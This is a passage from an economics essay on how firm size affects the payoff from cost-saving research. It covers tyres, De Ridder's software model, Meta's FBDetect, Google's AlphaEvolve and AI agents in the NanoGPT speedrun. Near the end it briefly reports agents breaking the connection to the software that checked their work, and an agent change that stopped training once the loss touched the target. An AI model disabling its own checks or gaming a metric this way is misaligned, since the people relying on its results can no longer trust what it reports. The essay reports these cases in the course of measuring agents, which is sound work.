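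The record of innovation is also evidence against a single cause. RPI describes tyres as the American industry with the fastest productivity growth of the early 1900s, and Simons attributes that growth to many innovations rather than a few great ones. Cost spreading can keep pushing small firms out only if innovations continue to arrive steadily.

A different weakness of dominant designs is that they are hard to date. Products acquire many standard features over the years, so a researcher who knows when the number of firms began to fall can usually find a feature that became standard around then. Klepper and Simons disputed some of the designs Utterback and Suárez picked. They also found that improvements to production were already important well before the supposed designs appeared.

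In all four histories, continuing innovation probably gave large early entrants an advantage that grew over time. It is less certain how much of that advantage came from spreading research costs over more output. Early entrants also had time to build brands and dealer networks, and no one has measured how the research costs and savings of a typical large tyre maker compared with those of a small one.

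### Software as a fixed cost

Industries have continued to concentrate in this way. Beraja and Buera (2026) write that several digital industries, like cars and penicillin, had a burst of entry followed by a shakeout, and that they concentrated quickly as they matured. Software also affects industries that do not sell it. A retailer, for example, can spread the cost of a stock-management program over all its shops.

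De Ridder (2024), in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy*, models a whole economy in which intangible inputs, such as software, raise a firm's fixed costs and lower its marginal costs. Firms that are better at adopting these inputs gain an advantage that discourages others from entering.

This can stop even a newcomer with a better product. Suppose an established firm and a newcomer can both make a product for $100 a unit, and customers would pay $5 more for the newcomer's version. The newcomer can charge $104 and win the market. Now suppose the established firm has paid for software that cuts its marginal cost to $90. It can drop its price as far as $90 to keep its customers, and the newcomer would have to charge less than $95 to win them over. Because each unit still costs the newcomer $100, it stays out of the market, and nobody builds on its better product.

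In De Ridder's model, growth can slow even as firms use more software. Productivity rises at first because the firms that adopt the software become more efficient, but later it grows more slowly because fewer firms enter and innovate. De Ridder estimated the model on data from French and American firms and found that it could account for both the slowdown in productivity growth since the mid-1990s and the rise in market power. In his 2021 slides on the same work, the trends to be explained include a fall in the entry rate of new firms from 14 to 8 per cent and a fall in the reallocation rate, which measures how fast activity moves between firms, from 30 to 23 per cent.

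De Ridder's results make software a plausible common cause of these trends, which otherwise seem to need separate explanations. But his model could reproduce the trends even if software didn't cause them. Several other things changed over the same decades, and De Ridder mentions that new ideas may have become harder to find.

*Information Technology and Returns to Scale* (Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard, 2024) uses detailed records of French firms' spending on hardware and software. Within the same industry, larger firms used more information technology (IT) relative to their other inputs. A single IT package that cost every firm the same amount would not explain this, because it would take up a smaller share of a large firm's costs. Large firms may buy many more packages, since each has its own break-even scale. But under the rule r = aq, spending would rise only in proportion to output, and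 in France IT rose faster than that.

Lashkari and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difficulty of running a large organisation. Coordinating a hundred shops is much harder than coordinating two. Because IT makes coordination easier, another computer system is worth more to the larger firm. This is an economy of scale in using the technology, separate from the saving from spreading its development cost.

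They measured the effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another. The elasticity of relative IT demand with respect to output was positive, meaning that firms with more output used more IT relative to their other inputs. If it were 0.1, for example, a firm with ten times the output would use about 26 per cent more IT per unit of other inputs. They also estimated that the elasticity of substitution between IT and other inputs is below one, which means firms can replace workers and other equipment with IT only to a limited extent.

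Cheaper computers should help large firms more than small ones. Suppose that IT makes up 8 per cent of a large firm's costs and 4 per cent of a small firm's. If the price of IT halves and neither firm changes what it buys, the large firm's costs fall by 4 per cent and the small firm's by 2 per cent. The large firm can then take business from the small one. In a 2020 version of the study, Lashkari and colleagues estimated that falling IT prices explained about half of the rise in French market concentration after 1990, and a similar part of the shift in business towards firms that spend a low share of their income on labour.

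Using falling prices makes this more convincing than a simple correlation between IT and firm size. Successful firms may buy more computers because they can afford them, but no French retailer's success caused the worldwide fall in computer prices. The estimate of one half still depends on the model's assumptions about how firms respond.

Whether customers benefit depends on which firms have the software and how hard they compete. Suppose ten firms each make 1 million units a year at a cost of $100 each. A program that costs $20 million a year would cut the unit cost to $90. None of the firms would buy it at its present size, since each would save only $10 million a year.

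If one firm expands, develops the program and keeps it to itself, it can charge just under $100, take the whole market and make about $80 million a year, while customers gain almost nothing. If two firms develop such programs and split the market, each has a full cost of $94 a unit, and competition can push the price down towards that level. Customers may then pay up to 6 per cent less, even though the industry has shrunk from ten firms to two. If an outside supplier licenses the program for $4 a unit, all ten firms can produce at $94, and the industry need not shrink.

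Customers can therefore gain or lose when an industry becomes more concentrated. Low prices after a shakeout are a good sign, but in De Ridder's model, the same low costs that benefit customers can later keep out a better producer.

### When a growing market stays concentrated

Some large markets remain in the hands of a few firms, even though growth in demand ought to make room for more producers. A $20 million program that is a serious obstacle in a small market is trivial in one a hundred times larger. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, Sutton explained the persistence of so few firms by sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves the industry.

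Some sunk costs are exogenous, meaning that technology determines them. An example is the cost of building the smallest chemical plant that works efficiently. Others are endogenous, meaning that firms choose how much to spend to beat each other. Sutton's main example was advertising, but research works in a similar way.

A simple model shows the difference. Suppose that customers spend a total of S on a product, that N identical firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and that entering the market costs each of them σ. In the standard version of this model, each firm earns S/N² before paying the entry cost. Firms keep entering until that profit only just covers σ, which gives

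N = √(S/σ).

A market four times as large therefore has twice as many firms. As it keeps growing, the share of each firm shrinks towards zero.

Now let the firms do process research as well, with nothing leaking to rivals. As in Levin and Reiss's model, each firm then spends α times its production cost on research, where α is the percentage fall in its unit cost when it does 1 per cent more. The condition for entry becomes

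σN²/S + α(N – 1) = 1.

As S grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, and the number of firms approaches 1 + 1/α. If α is 0.1, there can never be more than 11 firms, however large the market becomes. With an entry cost of $1 million, the two versions give these numbers of firms, rounded down:

| Size of market | Entry cost only | Entry cost and process research |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10 | 6 |
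| $1 billion | 31 | 10 |
| $10 billion | 100 | 10 |

Between the last two rows, the market grows tenfold but the number of firms doing research stays the same, so each firm's research budget rises from $9 million to $90 million. The extra research lowers each firm's unit cost by about 21 per cent, and the price falls by the same percentage because the number of competitors has not changed.

A market can support more firms when research brings smaller savings, up to 51 if α is 0.02. It can also support more when rivals can copy. In Levin and Reiss's model, with the earlier figures of 0.02 for α and 0.03 for γ, a very large market has room for 21 firms if no knowledge leaks and about 49 if all of it does. A large market can also consist of small parts, as with lasers, which Klepper called the exception that proves the rule. Different uses long required different kinds of laser, so research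 on one kind often didn't help with the others, and no firm could spread its research costs over the whole industry's output.

Sutton's theory sets a lower limit on how concentrated an industry can be, but does not predict the actual level. A real industry can easily be more concentrated than this minimum, because its firms may not be identical like those in the example. Some may have a head start, as in Klepper's model.

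Tests in other industries support the distinction between the two kinds of sunk cost. *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry* (Roman, 2010) studied shops in Chile. In types of retailing where endogenous sunk costs seemed unlikely, larger markets were less concentrated. Supermarkets, which Roman expected to compete more through advertising, were about as concentrated in large markets as in small ones. A study of chemicals by Lieberman, described in UCLA Anderson Review, compared the number of producers of each product with demand and plant cost. Sunk costs affected the number of producers, but more firms made a chemical when demand for it was higher. Neither study measured research spending, so they support Sutton's general argument more directly than its application to process research.

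## Small savings on the server fleets of Meta and Google

The histories of cars and tyres don't give the size of each saving or the amount of output it applied to, and cost spreading depends on both. Companies that run large computing services have published some of these figures. Meta and Google run enormous numbers of servers and employ engineers to make the software on them slightly cheaper to run. At this scale, even a saving of a few thousandths of one per cent can be worth having.

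### Meta's smallest slowdowns

Much of this work keeps costs from rising. Meta's programmers make thousands of changes a day, and some accidentally make a program use more processor time. Engineers call this a performance regression. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Meta uses to find regressions in running services and trace them to the change responsible. The system can detect a rise in processor use as small as 0.005 per cent.

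FBDetect monitors services including FrontFaaS, a platform on which tens of thousands of Meta's developers run code without managing the servers. FrontFaaS uses more than 500,000 servers, so a 0.005 per cent rise wastes about 25 of them. FBDetect also monitors Invoicer, a billing program that runs on 16 servers, where the same rise would waste less than a thousandth of a server. If a server costs $2,000 a year to own and run, a figure chosen only for illustration, the slowdown costs $50,000 a year on FrontFaaS and $1.60 on Invoicer. Yoon and colleagues list the number of servers FBDetect saves on Invoicer as "negligible".

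Meta's serverless platform has about 800 slowdowns a year. The median slowdown raises processor use by 0.048 per cent, equivalent to about 240 servers in a fleet of 500,000. About a tenth of the slowdowns raise it by only 0.005 to 0.01 per cent, but Yoon and colleagues estimate that these alone would have wasted around 4,000 servers. The estimate is plausible, since 80 slowdowns wasting 25 to 50 servers each would waste 2,000 to 4,000 in total.

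According to Yoon and colleagues, the slowdowns that FBDetect catches on FrontFaaS each year would waste more than half a million servers if nobody fixed them, about as many as the platform uses. The 4,000 servers that the smallest tenth of slowdowns would waste are less than 1 per cent of that total.

The half-million figure probably overstates what FBDetect saves. Developers would have noticed some of the larger slowdowns without it, and some slowdowns are not waste. Yoon and colleagues examined 61 real slowdowns for which FBDetect had found no cause. Of these, 28 had no clear cause, most often because Meta had released a new feature that everyone expected to need more processing.

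Part of the saving comes from fixing a problem that Meta's size creates. Slowdowns come from changes to code, and a company with 20 programmers makes far fewer changes than one with tens of thousands. The smaller company would not need twice as many servers to run its software after a year without FBDetect.

### What a large fleet can measure

A large fleet has a second advantage, which is separate from cost spreading. It can detect savings that a small fleet cannot measure. Processor use on a single server changes constantly as requests arrive and other machines fail or restart, so a tiny slowdown disappears in the noise. Averaging many readings makes it visible. Yoon and colleagues give the smallest change that a company can reliably detect as

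Δ ∝ √(σ²/n),

where n is the number of readings taken after the change and σ² is their variance, a measure of how widely they scatter.

If individual readings are typically 1 per cent away from their true average, the average of 100 readings is typically off by 0.1 per cent, and the average of 10,000 by 0.01 per cent. Detecting a change one-tenth as large therefore takes a hundred times as many readings. A fleet of 500,000 servers collects a hundred times as many readings in an hour as a fleet of 5,000, so it can detect slowdowns one-tenth as large.

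In a simplified model by Yoon and colleagues, a fleet 100 times larger loses ten times as many servers to undetectable slowdowns, but only a tenth as large a share of the fleet. The sizes of Meta's slowdowns give a better idea of how much this matters. Half of those that developers confirmed as real were below 0.048 per cent, and 90 per cent were below 0.241 per cent. A lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fits these figures well. The table below uses it to estimate what could be detected on three fleets with slowdowns like Meta's and equally noisy readings.

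| Servers | Smallest detectable slowdown | Share of slowdowns found | Share of waste found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.005% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 5,000 | 0.05% | 49% | 89% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 3% | 27% |

The middle fleet misses half of the slowdowns, but these are small and account for only about a ninth of the waste. The fleet of 50 misses almost three-quarters of the waste. The earlier example of three manufacturers shows the same pattern.

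Some savings are big enough that a company with 50 servers could easily detect them. Meta's Strobelight system records which parts of a program use the most processor time, and Meta feeds these records back into the tools that turn source code into a running program. Meta reports that this cuts processor cycles by up to 20 per cent on some of its largest services.

### Making up for a small fleet

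The formula also shows that reducing the variance makes small changes detectable without more servers. FBDetect does this by measuring subroutines, the small blocks of code that make up a program. A 0.005 per cent rise in a whole program's processor use is very hard to see, but if it comes from a subroutine that accounts for 0.1 per cent of the total, that subroutine's own use has risen by 5 per cent.

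If a program consists of k independent subroutines of equal size, each has 1/k of the program's variance, so measuring them separately shrinks the smallest detectable change by a factor of √k. Yoon and colleagues estimate k at about 12,000 for the serverless platform, which gives a factor of about 110. Real subroutines are neither independent nor equal, but the team reports that its methods cut variance by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In a simulation with 1,000 subroutines, detecting a 0.005 per cent slowdown took readings from 50 million servers when measuring the whole program, but only 50,000 when measuring the affected subroutine.

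Better methods can therefore make up for a large difference in size. A company with 5,000 servers that cut its variance by a factor of 1,000 could detect slowdowns about a third as large as those visible to a company with 500,000 servers that measured only whole programs. Meta has published the method and says most of the technology behind Strobelight is already public. If the larger company uses the same method, its greater number of readings again lets it detect smaller slowdowns than the smaller company can.

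A small fleet can also take more readings from each server and wait longer for an answer. FBDetect samples each Invoicer server about once a second, compared with once a minute on FrontFaaS, and examines a full day of readings instead of four hours. This gives Invoicer about 1.4 million readings, compared with 120 million for FrontFaaS. If the readings were equally noisy, Invoicer's smallest detectable slowdown would be about 0.05 per cent. Meta set the threshold at 0.5 per cent, probably because Invoicer's readings are noisier or because Meta saw no need for a finer threshold. Frequent sampling also slows programs. When Yoon and colleagues sampled a Python test program once a second, it ran about 0.8 per cent slower, although they say the overhead is lower for C++ programs such as Invoicer.

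Measuring subroutines also creates false alarms. If a programmer moves code from one subroutine to another, the second appears to slow down even though the program does the same work. Temporary faults cause many more. In one month, FBDetect's first stage flagged 3.96 million possible slowdowns on FrontFaaS, and its filters cut these to about 200. Developers gave a clear verdict on 70 of that month's reports and judged 49 of them real.

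The system uses the equivalent of hundreds of servers, a tiny amount compared with what it saves on FrontFaaS. Yoon and colleagues do not say how much Meta spent on the engineers who built and improved it over seven years, so we don't know how large a fleet must be for the system to pay for itself.

Meta also tests changes before they reach its services. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes ServiceLab, which runs the old and new versions of a program on reserved machines and compares them. For services that use tens of thousands of machines, it is designed to detect slowdowns of 0.01 per cent. One trial takes more than an hour on average, so ServiceLab runs many at once. This complicates the comparison, because machines of the same type differ slightly in speed. Wang and colleagues ran millions of experiments to find out which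 differences between machines matter. The type of processor and the location of the data centre, for example, mattered more than the make of the memory chips.

This kind of testing is strictly a fixed cost, because the number of trials needed to detect a 0.01 per cent slowdown depends on how noisy the trials are, not on how many servers will run the program. A company with 50 servers would need about as many trials as one with 50,000, and would spend far more on them than it could save. FBDetect instead takes its readings from servers that are already doing useful work, so a larger fleet supplies more readings at little extra cost.

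### When AI agents write the fixes

Finding a slowdown saves nothing until someone fixes it, but the fix may be trivial. In Meta's account of Strobelight, an engineer noticed that one of the company's largest advertising services was copying a list of data unnecessarily. Almost all of the effort went into finding the problem, which he fixed by adding a single character, an ampersand, to the code. Meta estimates that this saved 15,000 servers a year.

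In April 2026, Meta described AI agents that now do much of this investigation. When FBDetect traces a slowdown to a change, an agent collects the affected code and consults instructions based on senior engineers' experience. One instruction is that a program slowed by recording too many events can record a smaller sample of them. The agent then writes a fix and sends it for review to the programmer who made the change. Other agents use the same tools to write improvements to code that has not slowed down. According to Meta, automation can cut an investigation from about ten hours to 30 minutes.

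The survey *GenAI for Systems* (2026) describes ECO, a Google system that applies performance fixes written by language models directly to production code. The survey notes that such systems rely on extensive testing.

Cheaper fixes lower the break-even scale. Suppose an engineer costs $150 an hour. Ignoring the cost of running the AI, a ten-hour investigation costs $1,500 and a 30-minute one costs $75. If each server again costs $2,000 a year, a company with 100 servers spends $200,000 a year on them. Under the one-year rule, it should investigate only slowdowns of at least 0.75 per cent when the work takes ten hours, or about 0.04 per cent when it takes 30 minutes.

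But that company cannot detect a slowdown of 0.04 per cent. By the same reasoning as in the table of fleets, the smallest it can detect is about 0.35 per cent, so a twentyfold fall in the cost of an investigation only halves the smallest slowdown it can usefully pursue. As fixes become cheaper, small fleets become limited mainly by their ability to measure small changes.

On the same figures, every slowdown that FBDetect could detect was already worth fixing, since even the smallest detectable one on FrontFaaS costs $50,000 a year. Yet Meta says its engineers sometimes ignored slowdowns, because their time was limited and new products came first. In an hour spent on a fix, an engineer could have done other work, which may be worth far more to Meta than $150. AI agents therefore help Meta by clearing a backlog of fixes that were always worth making.

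Cheaper research does not necessarily narrow the gap in unit costs between companies that already do research. In the earlier example of two manufacturers making 1 million and 100 million units, suppose that research becomes ten times cheaper. Because the example assumes logarithmic returns, both firms' unit costs fall by 23 cents, and the gap between them stays at 46 cents. Companies that previously could not afford any research have the most to gain.

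Meta says that its efficiency programme has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power, enough for hundreds of thousands of American homes. It does not say how much of that came from AI, what the agents cost, or how often programmers reject their fixes.

### How AlphaEvolve searches for better programs

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaEvolve, a system that can improve any program whose results a computer can score (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a second program that scores the first. AlphaEvolve then repeats the following steps.

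1. It picks an earlier version of the program from a database, along with some other versions to serve as inspiration.
2. It shows these and their scores to Google's Gemini language models, which propose a change to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The new version goes into the database, where a promising one can become the starting point for later changes.

A search needs thousands of candidate programs, whereas an earlier Google system needed millions. Novikov and colleagues say this makes it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing to test each candidate. At that rate, a search with 3,000 candidates would use 300,000 hours. If an hour costs $1 and the engineers' time adds $200,000, the whole search costs $500,000. These figures are illustrative because Google does not report what its searches cost, and many programs take only seconds to test.

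Google's best-known result concerns Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine can run out of memory while some of its processors are still free, and those processors then sit idle because no further job will fit. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule for choosing between machines. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and m the fraction of its free memory. The rule that AlphaEvolve found gives each machine the score

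–(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two favour machines where the job would use up processors and memory in equal proportion.

Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is –3. Another has 8 processors and 64 gigabytes free, so m is 0.25 and the score is –3.25. The job goes to the first machine, even though it has less free memory, because the second would be left with a lot of memory and few processors to go with it.

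Google tested the rule in a simulator built from past records of its data centres, then used it across its fleet. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been running for over a year by May 2025 and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. A saving of that size is worth $7 million a year for every $1 billion a company spends annually on computing. If the rule cost $500,000 to develop, a company spending about $71 million a year on computing would recover that cost in one year.

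The white paper prints the rule in full, so anyone can copy it. But Novikov and colleagues describe it as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, so a company with a different mix of jobs might gain less from it, or nothing. To find its own rule, that company would need its own records and simulator. Google therefore gives away less of its advantage by publishing this rule than it would by publishing a method that works equally well everywhere.

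### Why a 23 per cent speedup saved 1 per cent

AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel used to train Gemini. A kernel is a piece of code that performs one heavily used calculation on an AI chip. This one multiplies large grids of numbers by splitting them into smaller blocks, and the best block size depends on the chip and the shape of the grid. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the size. The kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average, but Gemini's total training time fell by only 1 per cent.

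Making the kernel 1.23 times as fast shortened Gemini's training by only 1 per cent because the kernel accounts for a small part of training time. At that speed, the kernel takes about 19 per cent less time to run, so it must originally have taken about 5 per cent of the total. The improvement therefore applies to only about a twentieth of what Google spends on training Gemini.

Google's reports are less consistent about the labour that AlphaEvolve saved. Novikov and colleagues say that it replaced several months of engineering on the kernel with days of automated experiments, while Google DeepMind's announcement gives the engineering time as weeks. The announcement also presents a simplified circuit for one of Google's AI chips as a success, but the white paper says that other design software later found the same simplification independently, so AlphaEvolve may have saved little there.

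Google has since found other uses for the system. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a 20 per cent cut in the extra data that Spanner, a Google database, writes to storage for each request. It also reports that work on rules for short-term data storage took two days, while a similar effort had taken months. The percentages apply to different costs, so these savings cannot simply be added to the 0.7 per cent.

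### Selling AlphaEvolve to other companies

Cohen and Klepper assumed that process innovations are hard to sell. Google is now selling a means of finding them. Google Cloud, which rents computing to other businesses, began offering AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025. It opened the service to everyone in July 2026, as Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*.

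The customer supplies a starting program and an evaluator. Google's service proposes new versions, and the customer tests them on its own machines, which can be anything from a laptop to a supercomputer (InfoQ, 2026). This largely avoids the problem Arrow identified in selling information, because the customer pays for a search and can measure what it finds. Google does not have to reveal how its own data centres work.

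Several customers have reported large improvements. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the speed of one of its largest AI training pipelines after testing nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, improved the performance of its main product by 15 to 20 per cent. Kinaxis, a supply-chain software company, cut the running time of its forecasting programs by more than 90 per cent on test data.

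These percentages are much higher than Google's 0.7 and 1 per cent, probably because Google runs so much computing that it had already made most of the easy improvements to its own systems. Smaller companies stop looking sooner, which leaves more for AlphaEvolve to find. Larger percentage savings also let a search pay for itself at a smaller scale. If Klarna's search cost $500,000 and halved the cost of training, it would pay for itself within a year on a pipeline that cost $1 million a year to run.

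A large percentage saving can still be worth little money. FM Logistic, a warehouse company, used AlphaEvolve to find routes 10.4 per cent better than its previous routes, saving more than 15,000 kilometres of staff travel a year. At a walking pace of 5 kilometres an hour, that is about 3,000 hours, or less than two full-time jobs. Google Cloud describes the result as a set of readable rules that warehouse teams can adjust, so FM Logistic may be able to use them at other sites. The saving would then grow with the number of warehouses, while the cost of the search stayed the same.

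For this reason, selling AlphaEvolve removes only part of the advantage of size. A customer no longer has to build the search system, but it still has to write an evaluator and test the candidates. The cost of this work depends on how hard the problem is, not on how much the customer will use the solution, so the largest firm keeps a cost advantage, as it did with the flat licence fee in the earlier example.

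Setting up a search can take a lot of work. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it could set up most of its experiments on mathematical problems within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out how to specify their problems, often discovering missing constraints only after seeing what the system produced. A business with a clear measure, such as a program's running time, should find this easier. Testing can also be cheap for small problems, and Google offers a tutorial whose experiments run on one ordinary computer.

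Almost all the evidence about customers comes from Google's own announcements. Google chose which customers to feature, and it does not say how many searches failed or what the successful ones cost. Some of these customers report no saving. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, tested AlphaEvolve on its Frontier supercomputer and called the work "an encouraging first step". The announcements show that companies much smaller than Google can get large savings from the service, but not how often they do or how much they save after costs.

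Companies also have alternatives to buying from Google. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names three open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Sakana AI designed *ShinkaEvolve* to find good programs with far fewer candidates, which makes each search cheaper. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduced another open-source system, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine standard test problems. Those results do not show that it would do as well on a company's servers. General-purpose AI agents can attempt this work too. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026) tested seven combinations of agent and model on 20 tasks to speed up the training and running of AI models. The agents found some successful optimisations but repeatedly failed to finish their runs or broke the connection to the software that checked their work.

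Competition from free systems limits what Google can charge for AlphaEvolve and should make this kind of search available to many more companies. A small company that rents servers from Google Cloud can also share in Google's savings without running a search of its own. Better scheduling lowers Google's cost of supplying those servers, and competition with other cloud providers may lead Google to pass some of the saving on to customers.

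## What one per cent costs in the NanoGPT speedrun

Google doesn't say what its AlphaEvolve searches cost, so we can only guess the scale at which they break even. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time, gives a better idea of what a small saving costs to find. Entrants publish their code, so outsiders can estimate how much work each improvement took.

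Entrants must use eight of Nvidia's H100 AI chips to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web pages. Loss is lower when the model predicts the next piece of text better. The contest began with the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each entrant starts from the current record and may change almost everything about how the model works and learns. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds.

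Most of the later steps were small. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists every record since January 2025. Entrants saved 0.4 per cent by letting the chips compute and communicate at the same time, 2.4 per cent by installing a newer version of their training software, and 3.1 per cent by using a new form of attention, the part of the model that relates words to each other.

### How METR priced a saving

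In July 2026 METR estimated that cutting the training time by a further 1 per cent takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which it rounded to $2,500.

The estimate comes from two sources. METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. These records took 142 hours and saved a total of 9.8 per cent, or about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. Most of that time went on ideas that failed. The new form of attention, for example, was the only success among about 30 ideas its inventor tried over a Christmas break.

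METR also had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the code and discussion behind each record and estimate how long the work would take an experienced engineer. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1 per cent. But for the six records from the interviews, they totalled 37 per cent less than the contributors reported. Multiplying by 1.58 to correct for this gives 16 hours.

The correction is very uncertain because it is based on six records. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which puts the cost of a 1 per cent saving between about $1,600 and $3,900. The judge was also poor at telling individual records apart, and estimated about 7 hours for one that had taken its contributor 40.

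The true cost could well be higher, because the estimate leaves out work that was not for any particular record. One of the two contributors spent about 500 more hours over the year thinking about ideas and discussing them. That is 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours per record found in the interviews. The estimate also leaves out the work of researchers whose papers the entrants used. Computing adds little, since each of the two used only $3,000 to $4,000 of it across all their records.

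### Who gains from a 1 per cent saving

A developer that could apply such a saving to all of its own training would break even at $2,500 divided by 0.01, or $250,000 of training a year.

| Yearly training bill | Value of a 1 per cent saving | Gain after paying $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,000 | –$1,500 |
| $250,000 | $2,500 | $0 |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $9,997,500 |

The uncertainty in the price matters a lot to small developers but hardly at all to the largest one. If a 1 per cent saving costs $10,000, the break-even scale rises to $1 million, but the developer spending $1 billion still gains $9.99 million.

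Small developers can together reach the scale they lack individually by sharing research openly. If a thousand of them each spend $100,000 on training, they spend $100 million in total, so a 1 per cent saving is worth $1 million to the group. If they split the research cost equally, each pays $2.50 to save $1,000. Even three developers are enough, since each would pay $833 for the same saving.

But any member can refuse to pay and still copy the result. A developer that does the work alone and gives it away still loses $1,500. The speedrun works because its contributors do the research anyway, and one of them spent about $3,000 of his own money on it.

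Developers with tiny budgets depend on this kind of generosity. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes training a model about 30 times the size of the speedrun's. Vergnes worked in the evenings and drew heavily on nanochat, an open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A 1 per cent saving on that training run is worth $10, so Vergnes would have to repeat the run 250 times to recover $2,500 spent on research.

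Large developers can use the shared results too. The third speedrun record introduced Muon, a new optimizer (the rule for adjusting a model's parameters as it learns). According to METR, the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two far larger Chinese models, later adopted it. Muon gives large developers no cost lead because anyone can use it, but they can combine public techniques with private ones. Sharing a technique narrows their lead only to the extent that small developers would otherwise have lacked it.

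### Whether the savings carry over

Some speedrun improvements would be useless elsewhere. One entrant in Brunborg's list saved 0.6 per cent by fitting a setting more closely to the documents in the contest's dataset. METR warns that tricks suited only to small models probably won't transfer to large ones, although some algorithms save a larger share of the cost as models grow.

METR notes that developers may not know how well a new training method works on a leading model until they have spent millions of dollars on computing. If a test costs $2 million, the break-even scale for a 1 per cent saving rises from $250,000 to about $200 million. The developer spending $1 billion still gains about $8 million if the method works. But if only one method in ten works and each needs its own test, that developer spends $20 million on tests to find a saving worth $10 million a year.

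Developers can lower this cost by trying methods on medium-sized models first, or by testing several methods at once. A small developer may not need the expensive test, because its models are closer in size to the speedrun's. The cost of testing therefore mainly hinders developers that want to train large models on a modest budget.

The price of a saving may also rise as the easy ideas run out. METR found that it stayed roughly flat while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, but doubts that this would continue over a wider range. If the price stayed at $2,500, the developer spending $1 billion should keep buying 1 per cent savings until training the same models cost only $250,000 a year. That would take about 825 savings and cost about $2.1 million. A 4,000-fold cut in costs for so little money is not believable, so at some point the savings must become more expensive or stop carrying over.

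Progress in the contest soon stopped being steady and sped up. None of the records METR used to estimate its price had cut the time by more than about 8 per cent. Later in 2026 one record cut it from 67.6 seconds to 39.9, and in October Brunborg cut it to 6.7. That last step equals about 178 successive savings of 1 per cent. At $2,500 each, they would cost about $445,000, well above METR's estimate of $250,000 for all the human work on the contest up to April.

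Brunborg used idle processors to build a table of which words tend to follow each short sequence of words in the training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. It also receives hints during the final test, so a company that wanted the same benefit would probably have to keep the table and consult it whenever the model ran. Still, this single idea achieved more than the previous year and a half of small steps. The average price of a one per cent improvement is therefore a poor guide to what such an idea will cost.

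### How far an AI agent gets on the same budget

METR wanted a price for human work so it could compare people with AI agents. Its measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget up to which an agent improves the program more than human work of the same cost. Suppose an agent finds a 2 per cent saving with its first $1,000 and nothing more after that. People would need $5,000 to save 2 per cent, so the agent's horizon is $5,000, and people would do better with any larger budget.

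METR ran six AI models as agents, each starting from record 78, a time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100 chips for its experiments. In most runs, experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost.

Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that look faster by luck. When METR ran the agents' best versions again, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, still cut training time by about 1.5 per cent and 1 per cent respectively. If Opus 4.8 used its full budget, each 1 per cent cost about $6,700, well above the cost when humans do the work.

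The speedrun's maintainer reviewed these two agents' changes and judged about 70 per cent of them good enough to accept. He called them "mostly fiddling with knobs", meaning the agents adjusted settings instead of finding methods that would help with other models. His favourite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying where the training time went. He rejected others as brittle, such as a change that stopped training as soon as the loss touched the target.

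At $2,500 for each 1 per cent, the six horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300. The horizons depend heavily on the price of human work, as these figures for the two best models show.

| Human cost of a 1 per cent saving | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

People overtake the agents almost at once if human work is cheap, but the same agent runs look like good value up to about $10,000 if it is expensive.

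### Newer agents

These horizons are probably out of date. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, tested 18 models on another version of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. The agents had no internet access and started at 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in 8.7 days, closing 82 per cent of the gap. Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent and GPT-5.5 only 8. These are each model's best results, usually from at least three attempts.

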